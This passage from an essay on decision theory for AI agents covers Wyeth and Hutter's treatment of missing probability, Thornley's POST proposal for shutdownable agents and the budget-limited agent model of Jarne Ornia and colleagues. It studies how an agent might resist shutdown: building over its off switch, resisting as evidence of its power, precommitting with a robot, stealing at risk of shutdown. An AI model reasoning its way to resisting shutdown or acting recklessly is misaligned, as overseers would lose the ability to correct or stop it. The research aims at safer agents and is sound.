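Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor model of a world that carries on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of assigning that probability to possible futures, and evaluates each plan by the assignment that gives it the lowest value. This value is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities don't add up to one.

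In their example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst future that could follow a missing prediction pays 1 at every step. The value V of always choosing the risky action then satisfies

V = (1/4)(2 + V) + 1/2,

which gives V = 4/3. A third treatment, which Ray Solomonoff introduced, rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action |
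| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 1.33 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

If the risk of death is real, the rescaling agent makes the same mistake as the survivors-only rule. The worst-case agent also underestimates the danger, because it assumes it will keep collecting at least 1 per step. Its advantage is that its choices don't change when a constant is added to every reward, since this raises the value of every plan by the same amount.

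When rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst case is to receive no further reward, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value equals the value under the death reading. This may explain why the difference was easy to overlook. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out a similar ambiguity, in which two definitions of value for agents of this kind differ only when some probability is missing.

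Wyeth and Hutter also allow utilities over whole histories, including those that end early, so the utility of death can depend on the life before it, as it did for Greta and Hugo. The worst-case method can't represent all of these preferences. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, so their proposal still needs an argument for its pessimism.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

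The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that won't resist when people want to switch it off. In his post *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist would be difficult and costly, so he looks for motives that would keep them from resisting. Making an agent exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one doesn't solve the problem, because any small improvement to the long life gives it a reason to resist.

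Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes making the agent's preferences incomplete. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends with shutdown. The condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It lacks a preference between every two trajectories of different lengths.

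In Thornley's definition, the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. If the agent wants paperclips, it therefore always picks ten over five when both lives are the same length, but it picks at random between a short life with five and a long life with a million.

To get from trajectories to risky choices, Thornley makes further assumptions:

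- The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. He derives this from POST and three other conditions.
- If it lacks a preference between several lotteries, it won't pay to change their probabilities.
- Among lotteries with one fixed length l, its ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which gives a utility function u_l for that length.
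- Its choices between lotteries that involve two lengths determine how the units of the two utility functions compare.
- Its preferences are transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence.

He proves that if X and Y have the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent then chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given length l, and the sums run over the possible lengths. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent leaves the probabilities out, and so behaves as if it couldn't influence when shutdown happens.

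In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of resources to make a later shutdown more likely:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips | Sum without probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

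An expected utility maximiser resists. Thornley's agent doesn't, because resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer whether shutdown comes early or late.

The agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits for the $3.

### Which conditions this agent satisfies

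The agent's preferences are incomplete over lotteries in general, but complete among lotteries with the same possible lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent only chooses among lotteries that share the same possible lengths, because if it gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the usual way, no later evidence could convince it that this length was possible.

Independence holds among lotteries with the same fixed length but fails across lengths. Suppose early and late shutdown are equally likely under both X and Y. X gives 4 paperclips if shutdown is early and none if it is late, while Y gives none if it is early and 3 if it is late. The agent adds the expected paperclips given early shutdown to those given late shutdown, so it prefers X, with a sum of 4, to Y, with a sum of 3. Each lottery is then mixed half and half with one that guarantees early shutdown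 and no paperclips. Only a third of the chance of early shutdown in X's mixture comes from X, so its sum falls to 4/3. The sum for Y's mixture is still 3, so the agent prefers that mixture.

Thornley's weak form of independence says that if two lotteries are equally good and give each length the same probability, swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery should make no difference. His proof uses this condition only when the rest of the larger lottery has none of the same lengths. When the lengths overlap, his agent can violate it. For example, if X gave 3 paperclips instead of 4, the agent would be indifferent between X and Y but still prefer the mixture containing Y to the one containing X.

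If we count an early shutdown with a fixed result as death and a late one as survival, the agent ranks (p, F) and (p, G) as it would rank F and G if survival were certain, so separability given survival holds. When p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1, the agent ranks (p, F) against (q, G) only by average utility given survival. This is the survivors-only rule, except that the agent has no preference between certain survival and any prospect that carries a risk of death.

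Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "consequentialist" for agents whose preferences concern future states of the world, such as how many paperclips there will eventually be. Thornley's agent isn't purely consequentialist in this sense, because its preferences depend on how long it lives. But a whole trajectory is also a consequence of what the agent does, and if we treat trajectories as final outcomes, the agent satisfies the outcome-only condition, since only their probabilities affect its ranking. Byrnes's usage limits what goes into an outcome, which the formal conditions leave open.

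### Objections to ignoring the time of shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths would still allow shutdown whenever resisting has a cost, though it might seem likely to resist some of the time. His reason is that resisting only changes the probability of each length. Every length remains possible whether the agent resists or allows shutdown, so it has a definite preference between the two and does not choose at random.

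Resisting shutdown sometimes requires no sacrifice. For example, an agent may build a factory over its off switch because that is the best site. An agent may also resist because surviving would be evidence of its power. Suppose that, in the paperclip example, an agent that resists and keeps running would conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. The sum for resisting rises from 2 to 10, so the agent resists. Thornley expects such an agent to put as little effort as possible into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even better evidence of power, so its attempts would usually fail. This prediction is plausible, but it depends on what the agent believes about itself, which designers may find hard to check.

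Ignoring the time of shutdown also makes an agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user $1 through legal work or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running later. Working carries a 1 per cent risk of early shutdown and stealing a 99 per cent risk. The agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it is shut down early, although the expected total is about $100 from working and $3 from stealing. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This works for mistakes that people notice and can undo.

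The agent takes more care to avoid accidents than to avoid shutdown, because the length of its life depends on when it receives a shutdown signal. A robot hit by a car hasn't been shut down in this sense, so being unable to work afterwards makes that life worse than others of the same length. The robot therefore has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic.

A harder problem arises when the agent is about to receive news. Suppose bad and good news are equally likely. After bad news, the agent earns a total of $2 and shutdown is late. After good news, it earns $2 if shutdown is early, with overall probability 0.4, or $5 if it is late, with overall probability 0.1. In advance, the agent can build a robot that will swap these two probabilities:

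| Plan | Average if early | Average if late | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build the robot for free | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Build the robot for $1 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The robot only raises the share of late-ending lives in which the news is good, without making any particular life better. Thornley replies that making such commitments will usually cost something, and here a price of about $0.42 is enough to stop the agent from making one. Without the robot, the agent wouldn't pay to resist after hearing the news, because resisting would then be worse whether its life ended early or late.

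This reply is hard to combine with another of Thornley's. Other agents can sometimes exploit incomplete preferences through a series of trades, and his solution is for the agent to be resolute in McClennen's sense, making a plan and sticking to it. But a fully resolute agent doesn't need a robot, because it could plan to resist shutdown if the news is good and then do so. In the example, this plan beats doing nothing whenever resisting costs less than about $0.58. To avoid this, designers would have to make the agent resolute about trades but not about shutdown, and POST alone doesn't ensure that.

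### Training agents to vary the length of their lives

Thornley's training method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a round length. In a simplified example, an agent plays two rounds, each either short or long. A round earns 1, or 0.5 if it has the same length as the round before. Choosing the same length twice earns 1.5. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choice, so it can't alternate reliably. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2, which earns 1.75 on average. Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his coauthors tested it on simple reinforcement learning agents.

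*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents to move around small grids and collect coins. The agents could also press buttons that made the game last longer. The researchers measured "neutrality", which is highest when an agent makes every possible game length equally likely, and "usefulness", which compares an agent's performance with what is possible in a game of the same length.

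An agent that scores well on both measures has learned to randomise over lengths and still does its task well. But the neutrality score measures only how evenly an agent spreads its choices across lengths. Thornley's theorem also assumes that an agent that randomises between lengths won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely, and a high score doesn't establish that.

### A budget that runs out

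An agent may also stop because it runs out of money, energy or somebody's patience. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good. It can't lose more than it has, so a reward R affects it only as

max(−b, R).

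The agent maximises the expected sum of these limited rewards over a fixed number of rounds. It has no special attitude to risk or to its own survival, but it has a reason to gamble because its losses are limited, and a reason to be cautious because it could earn rewards in later rounds.

In their example, an AI assistant talks to a person whose patience is the budget. Asking for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The table gives the expected rewards in the last round:

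| Action | Full losses counted | Budget of 10 | Budget of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Very detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 | 6.5 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. It switches to the moderate answer once its budget exceeds 50.

An agent loses more by stopping early when many rounds remain. An assistant with a budget of 10 can then do better by asking for more detail, even though it needs 11 rounds of asking before it could survive a loss of 20. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that the agent switches away from the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

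They prove general versions of these results. With a large enough budget, the agent maximises expected reward, and the budget needed for this falls as the end approaches. With a small budget and a long future, it chooses the action most likely to keep it running, provided the gain in its chance of survival is large enough compared with the reward it gives up. With a small budget and little time left, it considers only the good outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and ignores how bad the others are.

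The user may still suffer the full loss of 100. Raising the penalty to 1,000 wouldn't help, because the assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome. In the last round, the assistant would ask for more detail if doing so earned more than 9. This remedy works only if the alternative and the dangerous action have no outcomes in common. Raising the reward for a satisfied user, for instance, would make the very detailed answer even more attractive.

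The model assumes a single resource and known probabilities, so it can't predict how much risk a real assistant would take. But it shows that cautious or reckless behaviour near a limit is poor evidence about an agent's utility of death, because the same agent can behave either way depending on its budget and the number of rounds left.
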